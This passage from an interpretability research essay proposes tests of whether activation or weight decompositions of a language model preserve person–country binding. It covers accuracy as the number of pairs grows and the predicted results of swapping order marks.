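These views lead to different predictions about binding. To compare them, researchers could first test whether a decomposition preserves correct answers as the number of pairs grows. They would give a model texts with two, five, ten and twenty pairs, replace its activity at every token with the decomposition's reconstruction, and ask about each person. For a decomposition of the weights, they would instead keep only the parts that it identifies as important for the text.

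Average reconstruction error is not enough. If the marks make up 1% of a vector's squared length, a reconstruction could leave them out completely and still capture 99% of it. Texts with two pairs aren't enough either. Suppose that order marks are evenly spaced on a line of length 1 and that the reconstruction adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Pairs | Distance between neighbouring marks | Chance that a middle mark ends up closer to another place |
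|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 79% |

The same reconstruction looks nearly perfect with three person-country pairs and fails with twenty. The original model also gets worse on longer lists, so the relevant result is the gap between its accuracy and the reconstruction's. Researchers should also include a question that needs no pairing, such as which countries the text mentions. If only the answers about particular people get worse, the decomposition has kept the concepts but lost the binding.

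The second part is whether edits re-pair the entities as predicted. For "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand", and assuming that the model relies on order marks, the predictions would be:

| Unit of explanation | Edit | Predicted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for marks | Exchange the marks at the two countries | Alice: Thailand, Bob: France |
| Pairs of features | Remove all products of "first entity" with the countries' marks | Alice: either country, Bob: Thailand |
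| Subspace | Exchange the two countries' coordinates in it | Alice: Thailand, Bob: France |
| Part of the weights | Reverse the sign of the part that compares marks | The other country for both people, in every text with two pairs |

With more pairs, swapping two marks should swap two answers and leave the others unchanged, which random damage is very unlikely to do. The researchers would also have to edit any copies of names and pointers to the answer, or choose texts in which these copies and pointers conflict with order.

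Feng and Steinhardt's swaps already pass the second part for two pairs, and Dai and colleagues changed the model's answers in somewhat longer texts. But both groups found their directions by comparing texts written for that purpose. Using latents from an SAE trained on ordinary text to re-pair entities would be much stronger evidence that sparse features can explain binding.
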